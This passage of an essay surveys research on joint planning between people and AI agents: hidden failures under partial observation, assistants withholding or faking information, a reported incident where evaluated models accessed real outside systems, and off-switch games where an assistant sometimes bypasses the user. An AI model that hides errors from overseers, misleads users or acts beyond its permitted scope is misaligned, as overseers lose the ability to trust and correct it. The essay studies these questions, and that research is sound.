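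Their examples show how each comes about. In one, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can suppress its error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed attempt. If she is too trusting, the agent learns to hide its failures. In another version, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If she is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to produce the log every time. A doctoral student makes the same mistake by spending the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

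The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the system has unlimited comparisons to learn from, and that evaluators choose noisily but in line with their beliefs. It also applies only where the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour, which partial observation makes possible but not certain. Lang and colleagues mention an unrealistic case in which the two are the same, because evaluators who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it could give correct feedback without observing anything. Tong's protocol helps the operator for a similar reason, since she knows the rule the robot follows.

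One remedy is to build the evaluators' limited view into the learning program. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had failed. The modified program found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information to identify what the evaluator valued. The program also needs a description of what evaluators believe about what they can't see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that the theoretical guarantee fails if this description does not cover their real beliefs, as happens in standard training, which assumes that they see everything. *RLHS* (2025) adds that evaluators can also mispredict how an answer will serve them later, whereas Lang and colleagues count only what happens during the interaction.

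Lang and colleagues tested their examples with synthetic evaluators. There is now more evidence from language models, but little of it isolates the effect of an evaluator's partial view. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late stage of a model's training after giving each different beliefs about what its grader rewards. The early version broke an explicit promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In the late version, the second rate fell to 9 percent, and the gap between the two conditions was much wider. This fits the idea that training ties a model's honesty to what it expects the grader to reward, but it does not show that hiding things from the grader caused the change.

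The obvious response is to let someone see more. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models alongside a monitor that reads the whole record of a task. The agent loses points for any deception the monitor can substantiate. This reduced deception more than the best rival methods did. Their guarantee holds only if the program that checks the monitor's claims is accurate enough and the penalty outweighs whatever the agent gains by looking good.

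### When an assistant that shares the goal hides things

An assistant can hide information from a human even when nothing went wrong in its training. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants but sometimes does best by limiting what she observes.

When an assistant and a human want the same result, the assistant can have reason to reveal its own failures. Suppose an assistant installs software on a remote machine with logging turned off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not. Without a log, she should not run it, because she would lose 0.5 on average. If she has a log, she can run it only when the installation has worked, and she gains 0.5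 on average. The assistant therefore turns logging back on, even though this reveals its failures. An agent under Lang and colleagues' training hides errors because it is scored on the human's opinion of its work. Here the assistant is scored on the actual outcome, which improves when the human is well informed.

Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information. They found three reasons for a fully aligned assistant to interfere.

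An assistant may hide information from a human because it has no other way to tell her something. For example, she asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which ones will work with her other software but can't send her a message, so it removes the incompatible versions from the list, and she picks one that works. The assistant has no such reason to hide anything if it has no private knowledge or can freely send her everything it knows. Whether it is hiding information at all also largely depends on how one looks at it, because a human who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one.

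An assistant may mislead the user to learn what she prefers. Suppose it will later have to choose between two types of computer on her behalf. Both machines on offer today are the same type, so her choice between them would not reveal which type she prefers. If the assistant makes one appear to be the other type, it can learn her preference from what she picks. It would still have this reason to mislead her if it could send her messages, because she is the one who has the missing information. It would not have this reason if both could communicate freely, or if she chose with the assistant's need to learn in mind. Emmons and colleagues thought the second condition implausible here, because the two would need to agree in advance on a code in which picking a particular machine conveyed something about machines that aren't on offer.

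In the model that Emmons and colleagues use, people make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. A person has to choose between two settings of a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. A long manual would tell her which is right and how much it is worth, while a short summary would tell her only which is right. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73 percent of the time when the right setting is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. With the summary, she treats the right setting as worth its average value of 4, chooses correctly 98 percent of the time, and averages 3.93. The gain from the summary is tiny, but it doesn't depend on either side having private knowledge, so exchanging information would not remove it.

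They also simulated a human choosing among five products, each with one quality that only she could see and another that the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid made the result worse. The more it knew, the more products it should hide, up to the point where hiding kept too much of her own knowledge out of the choice. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her.

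Helpful and harmful hiding can look identical to an overseer. A product manager who discovers that her coding agent left 40 warnings out of its report can't tell from the omission alone whether the agent was sparing her irrelevant detail or protecting its score. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they have withheld something and let users override that choice. They also doubt that communication solves as much in practice as in their theorems, because people need time to read messages and the two sides sometimes misunderstand each other.

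### A security test with a false premise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a case in which both the company and its models misunderstood the situation. Anthropic had set its Claude models exercises that involved breaking into fictional systems to retrieve a hidden piece of information. In six runs, models instead gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

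The instructions told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environments, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing. So the principal passed on a mistake as part of the strategic context, and it also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

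The models found working connections to outside systems, an execution detail that Anthropic lacked. But for most of each run they assumed those systems were part of the exercise, as the instructions implied. Their responses to later evidence varied. One model recognised that its target was real and continued, in some runs reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Another suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself otherwise. The third concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic infers these beliefs from the models' written reasoning, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This is the company's own account, and it was still discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR when it published.

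Anthropic learned what had happened only after a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 past runs, beginning on 23 July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's own records for about three months.

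## What joint planning is and what must pass in each direction

Joint planning is an attempt to expose mismatches like the one in Anthropic's security exercises while there is still time to change the work.

Joint planning is a two-way exchange of information, before and during the work, in which both parties shape the plan and revise their models of the task. What either party says must be able to change the plan. If their models conflict on something that matters, at least one party has to revise theirs. The parties don't need equal authority. A manager can make every final decision and still plan jointly, as long as what the agent tells her can affect what she decides.

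### Orders, handovers, approvals and logs

Suppose the product manager types "turn the scheduling application into a contact manager" and the coding agent starts work. She has given an order, and information has passed only from her to the agent. Even if she added the customer, the deadline and the ban on birthdays to the order, she would still know nothing about the guest lists.

In a full handover, the principal gives the agent the task and the right to make every decision about it. This saves her time and may work well if she has told the agent enough. But she is still responsible for the result, and she has no plan of her own to compare the work against.

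When an agent submits a plan for approval, information passes from the agent to the principal. The agent lists twelve steps, and she accepts or rejects them. Step seven is "merge duplicate contacts," but she can't tell from this that the agent will be guessing which guests are the same person. If she rejects the plan without comment, the agent doesn't learn what was wrong with it. The same planning screen can support joint planning if she can write "the old calendar has to keep working until June" beside step four and the agent then rewrites the steps that would have broken the calendar.

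A shared log gives both parties the same record, but neither has to read it, and neither can tell from the log alone what the other has taken in.

### Acting together

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2022) uses an example from Margaret Gilbert to distinguish acting together from acting side by side. Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to one another to avoid collisions, but they are not walking together. Similarly, a manager and an agent may predict each other's next moves well enough to avoid conflict and still have no shared plan.

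*A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the three features that Bratman required in his original account of 1992. Each party responds to what the other does and intends, each is committed to the joint activity, and each is committed to supporting the other. (Bratman softened the last requirement. It is enough that each would help in at least some relevant circumstances.)

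The account also requires subplans that mesh, meaning that the parties could carry them all out together. Suppose the manager plans to keep the old calendar running until June, and the agent plans to rename the database table that stores the meetings. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but they don't mesh because the calendar reads that table under its old name. To fix this, either the agent needs to hear that the calendar has to keep running, or the manager needs to hear that renaming the table would stop it, though she doesn't need to know how the table works.

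Bratman's later version describes two people who intend to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both go, and intends this to happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of a car. They intend to get there by subplans that mesh and by responding to each other. Each will keep the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is largely out in the open, so each can find out about the other's part.

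These are sufficient conditions, and Bratman leaves open whether they are necessary. They don't require the travellers to have the same reasons for going. That helps with delegation, because a coding agent doesn't have to care about keeping a large customer as long as its subplan leaves that customer's calendar working. The conditions don't guarantee honesty either. Bratman discusses cases where one person has drawn the other into a shared intention through coercion or serious deception.

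Some of this may apply to software even if software doesn't intend anything. Bratman says that people can hold the more complicated parts of these intentions implicitly, as a disposition to keep track of the other's role and respond to it. Engineers can try to build that disposition into a program and test for it without first deciding whether the program has a mind.

### Full plans and partial plans

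A plan can leave many details open. Bratman decides to visit his sister in Boston next month and buys an air ticket, without yet knowing how he will get from the airport to her house. He has limited capacity to work out such details in advance, and he may know more later. The unfinished plan already rules out a ticket to Paris, and he can use it to see what he still has to settle.

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, made this idea precise enough to guide the design of computer agents. They call their model SharedPlans, and they show that agents which satisfy it also have Bratman's three features. In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. A recipe, in their terminology, is a set of actions that would together amount to doing the task. To have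 a collaborative plan for dinner, Kate and Dan need:

- a mutual belief about the recipe, even if the recipe is incomplete;
- an intention on each side that dinner gets made, and that the other succeeds in his or her part;
- plans for the parts, which can be individual (the lasagna) or shared (the dessert).

The second item uses an unusual kind of intention. Kate intends to make the appetizer. She can't intend to make the lasagna, since that is Dan's job, but she can intend that he be able to make it. She doesn't have to work out how to make lasagna, but this intention constrains her own plan. If they both need the same pan at six o'clock, she has a reason to use it earlier or to raise the problem with him.

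A full plan settles every action down to the level where somebody can simply do it. A shared plan can be partial because the group may have only part of a recipe, the people responsible for some parts may not have worked out how to do them, or nobody may yet have taken on a part. Grosz and Kraus hold that having even a partial plan requires a complete plan for finding out what to do. Kate can therefore have a partial plan to assemble a bicycle from a kit when all she knows is that there are instructions in the box, because she knows how to find out the rest.

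At the start of the contact-manager project, neither the manager nor the agent knows how to decide which guests are the same person. They could write "merge duplicate contacts" and treat the plan as finished. Or they could leave the method open and agree that the agent will examine 200 meetings, report how many guests it can identify with confidence, and then settle the method with the manager. The second plan reflects what they know more accurately, even though it looks less complete. Plans can also lose detail. If the 200 meetings show that names alone are useless, the shared plan becomes more partial again while the two look for another method.

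Even in a full shared plan, no one has to know every part. Dan can decide every step of making the lasagna while Kate knows only that he has a recipe and can carry it out. Joint planning can therefore succeed even when most of the information asymmetry remains.

Grosz and Kraus also describe contracting out, as when Kate and Dan hire somebody to redo their floors. The hirer must believe that the deal will get the floors done and intend that the contractor succeed, but the contractor does not have to join the plan for the whole house. A plain order to a coding agent is more like this than like the dinner. Contracting out works well when the contracted work is separate from everything else, but badly when the contractor finds something under the floorboards that ought to change the plan for the kitchen.

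The model has gaps that its designers acknowledge. It requires agents to believe outright that they can do whatever they intend, though it would be more realistic to require only that they think success sufficiently likely. It also specifies what a group must agree on but does not fully specify how the group reaches agreement.

### Knowing what the other knows

Kate and Dan's belief about the recipe has to be mutual, meaning that each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. Ordinary delegation often fails unless each party at least believes that the other shares the belief.

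Suppose the agent has found that the guest lists are free text, and the manager then tells it to merge duplicates automatically. If she already knows about the free text, she may have accepted some wrong merges to save time, and the agent should go ahead. If she doesn't know, it should stop and tell her. The agent has the same fact about the data and the same instruction in both cases, so it can't tell which case it is in unless it also knows what she knew when she gave the instruction.

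The manager also needs to know what the agent knows. If the agent has read about the ban on birthdays in an old file but the manager doesn't know that, she has to repeat the rule or check every new field herself. In Tong's warehouse, too, the robot's request worked as a warning only because the operator knew when the robot would ask, and the robot could count on her knowing.

In theory, beliefs about beliefs can nest forever, but in practice people rarely reason many levels deep, as Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) note in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*. The survey classifies work on human–AI interaction by whose model of the task the work changes. Its framework includes what each party believes about the other's model, but no deeper levels.

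*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, takes the term "common ground" from research on conversation. It means the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two speakers share and need in order to communicate. People build common ground when one presents something and the other shows that he has accepted it, often with just a nod. The paper argues that a user who states a goal therefore also needs a way to check how the agent understood it, and whether she has correctly understood what the agent plans to do.

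An agent that replies "understood" gives the principal almost nothing to check. If it replies that it will leave the meetings table alone until June and store no dates of birth, she can check whether it has the two rules right. She still won't know whether it will follow them, because a language model can restate a rule correctly and later break it.

### What goes down and what comes up

The principal passes down strategic context, much as armies pass down a short statement of purpose called commander's intent. The agent passes up any details of execution that are relevant to the plan. The table continues the invented part of the contact-manager example.

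| Direction | What passes | In this project | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Purpose | The change is meant to keep one large customer | The agent builds features that customer won't use |
| Down | Ranking of aims | A working calendar matters more than an early finish | The agent breaks the calendar to meet the deadline |
| Down | Outside limits | The lawyers forbid storing birthdays | The agent adds a birthday field, as many contact managers have one |
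| Up | Feasibility | The data can't show whether two guests are the same person | The manager promises the customer a clean contact list |
| Up | Cost | Matching guests by hand would take two weeks | She sets the delivery date too early |
| Up | Dependencies | The calendar reads the table that the agent wants to rename | She approves the step that breaks the calendar |
| Up | New risks | The customer's nightly export would also copy private notes about contacts | The notes reach another company's system |

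One message in each direction may not be enough, because the rows depend on one another. The manager may never have ranked the calendar against the deadline, since she didn't know they conflicted. She can do so once the agent tells her that keeping the calendar will take two more weeks. Her answer changes which methods the agent should consider, and those may have drawbacks of their own. We call joint planning an exchange mainly because each side's message can affect what the other says next. An order followed by a report also has messages in both directions, but the report arrives too late to affect the order.

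Bansal and colleagues give a broader list of twelve challenges in communication between people and AI agents, sorted by direction and by whether they arise before, during or after the work. Three concern what the user must convey: what the agent should achieve, which preferences it should respect, and what it should do differently next time. Five concern what the agent must convey: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether its work had side effects, and whether it achieved the goal. The other four arise in both directions: how to help the user verify the agent's behaviour, how to keep that behaviour consistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to take into account.

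The downward items fit the table fairly well. In one example, a user gives an agent a destination, preferred airlines and meeting times, but the agent misunderstands the purpose of the trip. It plans a holiday instead of a business trip, booking scenic flights with several stops and a resort far from the meetings.

The upward items fit less well. Most of them concern the agent's own abilities, actions and results, while feasibility, cost and dependencies are facts about the task. Bansal and colleagues do include such facts in their examples. They say that a shopping agent should alert the user if it finds that some goods are out of stock, or that the cheapest shop won't ship until next month. But an agent could report accurately on everything it was doing and still leave out the fact that should have changed the plan. They based their list on experience of building agents and on earlier research,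 and they don't claim that it is complete.

The level of detail is probably the hardest of the twelve. In one hypothetical example from Bansal and colleagues, an agent deletes old files without asking and destroys project documents. In another, an agent reports every draft and schedule change for a user's social media accounts, and among dozens of notifications the user misses the important one, about a post that will now go out during a sensitive industry event. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents ask permission for steps that are expensive, irreversible or likely to violate the user's preferences, and give more detail about steps that would surprise her. But to know what would surprise her, the agent needs some idea of what she expects.

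### Explaining a plan until it makes sense

Researchers in AI planning have turned that last requirement into a method called model reconciliation. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati set out its foundations in 2021. A machine makes a plan from its own model of the task, and the plan seems strange to a person who expected something else. The machine then compares its model with its estimate of the person's model, and explains the differences until the plan makes sense to her.

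Say the coding agent proposes to copy every meeting into a new table, which will take a day, but the manager expected it to change the old table in an hour. The agent may know 300 facts about the application that she doesn't, but it only needs to tell her that the calendar still reads the old table. The method is attractive because the agent tells her only what would change her expectations, so she doesn't have to read the other 299 facts.

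To make the selection, however, the machine must already know her model. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, consider this unrealistic for a home robot, since stating everything one believes about a kitchen would be a great burden. Zahedi and colleagues surveyed research on machines that correct a person's understanding of a task and found that all of it similarly assumed the machine's estimate of the person's model was accurate.

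A larger problem for oversight is that the method assumes the machine is right. If the agent is mistaken and the calendar stopped using the old table last year, the same explanation would persuade the manager to accept a day of useless copying. Research in which a robot learns from human demonstrations makes the opposite assumption, that the person is the expert. Neither assumption is safe when the principal knows the purpose and the agent knows the details.

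### When neither side starts out right

In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop both assumptions. In their setup, a human and a robot share a task. A true description of the task covers everything that matters to it, including each one's abilities and preferences, but each starts with an incomplete version. Each uses its version to form a policy (a rule for what to do) and to predict the other's policy.

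Write *r* for what the robot will do and *r′* for what the human expects it to do. Write *h* for what the human will do and *h′* for what the robot expects of her. The two parties should exchange explanations that minimise

*d*(*r′*, *r*) + *d*(*h′*, *h*),

where *d* is some measure of how far apart two policies are. The exchange is complete when both distances are below a small threshold, *ε*.

Their planned test case is a dinner party, and a small version with invented facts shows how the measure works. The human and the robot both know that six guests are coming and that dinner is at seven. Only the human knows that one guest is allergic to nuts and that the good plates can't go in the dishwasher. Only the robot knows that the oven is broken and that the freezer is nearly full.

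Moorman and colleagues define the edit distance between two lists as the number of facts one would have to edit to make them the same, which is four here. The distance *d* is the number of wrong expectations. The human has two, because she expects the robot to bake a lasagna and wash the good plates by hand, while it intends to make pasta with walnut sauce and put the plates in the dishwasher. The robot has one, because it expects her to boil water, while she intends to heat the oven. So *d* is three.

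She turns on the oven. The robot says it didn't expect this and asks her to explain. She says it's for the lasagna. A language model then judges which of them is missing information and which fact would fill the gap. The robot tells her that the oven is broken, and she repeats this to confirm she has understood. Later she sees the walnuts and interrupts to mention the allergy, so the robot switches to tomato sauce. Finally, she tells it about the plates.

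| Moment | Edit distance between the lists | Her wrong expectations of the robot | Its wrong expectations of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| After the oven | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After the allergy | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After the plates | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The exchange is complete, although the lists still differ by one fact. The human never hears about the freezer, but nothing either of them does depends on it. Task models can be compatible in this way without being the same.

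The formula measures only how well the parties predict each other, so it can't detect a mistake they share. If both lists put dinner at seven but the invitations put it at six, each party would predict the other perfectly and the sum would be zero. Moorman and colleagues plan to measure accuracy separately, as the edit distance between the human's final list and the true one. But they define the true list as everything that either party knew at the start, and they test only incomplete lists with no false entries, so their experiment couldn't detect a shared mistake either.

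Reconciliation can also start too late. Both parties begin work at once, and they reconcile their plans only when the human interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect. The human may not think about the plates until the robot is loading them. That is probably soon enough for plates, but it would be too late for a deleted database, so the parties would need to compare their lists before starting, at least on steps they can't undo. The formula also leaves out the effort of talking, so it doesn't favor one well-chosen explanation over fifty.

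The paper proposes an experiment with human participants and reports no results. Besch and colleagues have since built a related system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. A user can ask why the robot won't do something, such as open a drawer, and a language model searches the robot's records for the reason. The robot may not know the object or the action, it may not have located the object in the room, or its records may show that a precondition isn't met. Sometimes there is no disagreement, and the robot could have done what the user wanted. If the robot says that the drawer is already open, the user can answer that it is closed, and the robot corrects its record.

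They tested the system on 40 short episodes, running each three times in a simulation of the robot. It was right every time when explaining that the robot had not located an object, and 79 percent of the time when explaining a missing precondition. Its suggestions for recovering a missing object were right 78 percent of the time. Some errors came from names. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. With a dictionary of unusual terms, accuracy on preconditions rose to 92 percent.

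These results show that software can often find the relevant disagreement without a complete model of the user. The researchers scored the robot's answers against expected ones and have not yet run a study with users, so we don't know whether users come to understand the task better. The correction step also relies on the user being right about preconditions. If she says the microwave is open when it is closed, the robot's record becomes wrong.

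### Agents made of agents

Bratman, and Grosz and Kraus, explain acting together through individuals' intentions, without assuming a group mind. Some AI safety researchers want a theory that takes groups more seriously as agents. They point out that agents often consist of other agents, as a company consists of departments and a state of citizens, and they call this hierarchical agency. They hope for mathematics that describes the whole and its parts with the same kind of object, much as game theory provided mathematics for conflict and cooperation between separate players.

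In such a theory, each level could have its own beliefs and goals, including goals about the other level. A company may want its staff to be more loyal, while the staff try to change what the company does. The theory should also express when the larger agent treats its parts well. These are only requirements so far. One candidate for meeting them is active inference, an approach from neuroscience that describes perception and action in terms of prediction, with influence running both up and down between levels.

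Sceptics agree that it would be useful to know when a group counts as a single agent, but they doubt that hierarchy is the right way to approach the question and think it may be better to finish the theory of single agents first. Others object to the word "hierarchical" because it also applies to a theory whose three layers do three different things, which doesn't show that the same description fits every layer.

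The sceptics seem to be right about one manager and one coding agent. The conditions for a shared plan apply to that pair without changes, and they also apply between the manager and her superiors, or between the coding agent and its subagents. The larger theory might help when the principal is an organisation whose parts disagree. Suppose the sales department has promised the customer a working calendar until June, but the finance department plans to shut down the calendar's server in March. If the agent asks the manager which matters more, she has no ranking to give it, because the company hasn't made one.

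## How sharing information changes the result and who should decide

A manager and an agent who plan together still have to settle who makes each decision. Often each knows something the other doesn't, so leaving the decision to whoever knows more may not work. Researchers who study whether a machine should let a person switch it off have worked through this problem in games small enough to solve by hand.

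### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. Both receive the same payoff, which is the action's value to the human if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. She knows that value, but the robot has only an estimate. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is then worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because she will stop the action if it is harmful and otherwise let it go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

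Deference means waiting for the principal's decision instead of acting alone. In this game the robot defers because the human has the information it needs and uses it well. If she chose wrongly a fixed share *e* of the time, waiting would be worth 9 − 11*e*, and the robot would do better to act at once if she erred more than about 18 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't be able to switch the car off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

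The human in this game knows everything relevant that the robot knows, but a product manager's coding agent has read files that she hasn't.

### Deleting files

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the three options and the shared payoff but lets each side see only part of the situation. In its main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant gets code for this from another agent and inspects it to learn whether it is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. The four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 0 if nobody runs the code, and otherwise it is as follows.

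| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for the user and neither can say anything else. On version 1.0, approving yields +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0, approving yields −1 or +5, an average of 2, so she approves. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

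With legacy code, though, she wrongly refuses on version 1.0, where the code would work, and wrongly approves on version 2.0, where it fails. Waiting with legacy code therefore averages −0.5, while running it immediately averages +1. With modern code both of her answers are right, so the assistant should still wait. Running legacy code immediately and waiting with modern code gives an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues found that no other pair of strategies does as well.

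If an assistant wants exactly what the user wants, and the user reasons perfectly from what she knows, the assistant should bypass her half the time.

One word from either side would raise the payoff to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. The assistant could say "legacy" or "modern" and let the user decide, or the user could name her version and let the assistant decide. The payoff is the same either way, so we can't use it to choose between the two arrangements, even though the assistant always defers when the user decides and never defers when it decides itself.

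### When the user learns more

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may defer less to a user who is better informed. In a variant of the game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Type A code works on 1.0 and 2.0, and type B code works on 1.1 and 2.0. The assistant sees the code's type, and the six combinations of version and type are equally likely.

| User's version | Type A | Type B |
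|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user knows only the first digit of her version. If that digit is 2, she approves everything. If it is 1, type A is worth −0.5 on average and type B −1, so she refuses both. The assistant can't improve on this by acting alone, so it always waits. The average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now she looks up the full version number. She refuses on 1.0, where the code is worth −2 on average, and approves on 1.1, where it is worth +0.5. If the assistant kept waiting every time, the payoff would rise to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. But with type A code, she would refuse a gain of 1 on 1.0 and approve a loss of 2 on 1.1. The assistant does better to run type A immediately and wait only with type B, which gives (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. Her extra knowledge helps them both and halves how often the assistant consults her.

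She has to give one answer for both types. When she knew only the first digit, refusing was reasonable for either type. Now that she knows the full number, her answers on versions 1.0 and 1.1 suit type B but are wrong for type A.

Keeping the assistant ignorant doesn't reliably make it defer either. In another of their examples, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a program, which always helps a novice programmer but helps an expert only if there are many bugs. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many, it should defer to the programmer unless there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it should defer only when there are few. It therefore defers less often, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

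### What holds in every such game

Whatever the payoffs, giving either side more information or more messages to send never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together. With messages, this is because they can always ignore the new ones and play as before.

Who should defer to whom follows a rule only in extreme cases. If one side already knows everything the other knows, it can make every decision without loss, even if neither knows the whole situation. If the assistant can report everything it sees, the user can also make every decision without loss, because she then knows as much as the assistant does. The same holds with the roles reversed.

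Partial communication can move deference in either direction. In one of Garber and colleagues' proofs, the assistant can find itself in any of three situations. If it can't send messages, it does best to wait in all three. If it has two messages, it can use them to tell the user which of two situations it is in, and it acts alone in the third, where acting does some harm half the time but is worthwhile on average. If it has three messages, it can report everything and wait every time. The best payoff rises at each step, from 7.5 to 9.75 to 10.25, while deference falls and then recovers. (With the published numbers, an assistant that has two messages could also wait every time and still average 9.75. Raising one of the payoffs slightly breaks the tie, so the general claim survives.)

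All of this assumes that both sides find the best pair of strategies, which can be hard in large games. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient ways for a human and an assistant to learn nearly optimal strategies over many rounds, but only for games where the human alone has private information.

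### Does the exchange have to run both ways?

The result about full reports poses a problem for the case for joint planning. If a complete report from one side is enough, a principal and an agent could skip the two-way exchange. The agent could report everything it found and let the principal decide, or the principal could explain everything she wants and let the agent decide.

One reply is that complete reports are rarely possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human can't write down correctly what she values, so she can't give a complete report. The manager, in turn, has limited time to read a complete report from the agent. A two-way exchange might instead let each side send only what the other needs.

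A small game from Garber and colleagues supports this. The user sees one of four things and the assistant sees one of five. Without messages, the best average payoff is 1. If the user can first send a single yes-or-no message, it rises to 1.3, the highest the game allows. Fully reporting what she sees would take two such messages, but one is enough because the assistant can use it to work out whether it still needs her input. If it does, it waits, and her approval or refusal supplies the remaining information. It waits in two cases out of five, so she makes an average of 1.4 yes-or-no choices instead of two.

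The saving can be much larger. Suppose a product manager knows which of 100 customers a contact manager is for, and which of 100 kinds of data the lawyers allow the company to store. The coding agent has read every customer's file and knows which one extra kind of data each customer wants. They have to decide whether to add the kind this customer wants. The product manager would have to name the customer and pass on 100 legal rulings for the agent to decide alone, and the agent would have to list what all 100 customers want for her to decide alone. If they talk, she names the customer, the agent answers "birthdays," and she says no. Two short messages and a decision replace a list of about 100 items, because each learns from the other's message what to look up.

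So the reply works when reports are long or hard to produce, but not in the File Deletion Game, where one word is enough to convey the missing information, or when an orchestrator can easily give a subagent its whole record. In those cases a one-way report is simpler and works just as well.

The second part of the reply is that neither side knows what the other needs, and the games can only partly test this. In the example with 100 customers, the manager doesn't know which ruling matters and the agent doesn't know which file matters, but both know what kinds of fact the decision depends on. Garber and colleagues assume that both sides know the payoff table and the chance of each situation. A real agent may not know that storing a birthday raises a legal question, so it won't ask. Talking might bring the question up by accident, but a game in which both players already know every question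 can't measure how often that would happen.

### A user who ignores why the assistant asked

In the File Deletion Game, a user who knows the assistant's strategy can infer that the code is modern when the assistant waits. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores what the waiting implies, like the myopic operator in Tong's warehouse. More information can lead to a worse result for this user.

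Their example has three possible situations, and the assistant sees whether its code is of type A or type B. The six combinations of situation and code type are again equally likely.

| Situation | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the user can recognise situation 3 but can't tell 1 from 2. She refuses in situation 3 and approves otherwise, because the code is then worth +0.25 on average. The assistant can predict this, so it waits with type A and switches itself off with type B. The payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

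If she can also tell situation 1 from situation 2, she sees that the code averages −0.5 in situation 2 and refuses it there. She does this to avoid type B code, which the assistant would have kept from running anyway. The assistant's best choice is then to wait with both types, and the payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

A user who drew the right conclusion from being asked would get 1/2 in either case, so the extra information does harm only because this user ignores the assistant's choice. Garber and colleagues think such users are realistic, citing experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about each other. They also note that an assistant serving such a user could have a reason to keep her less informed, which resembles the hiding that Emmons and colleagues found.

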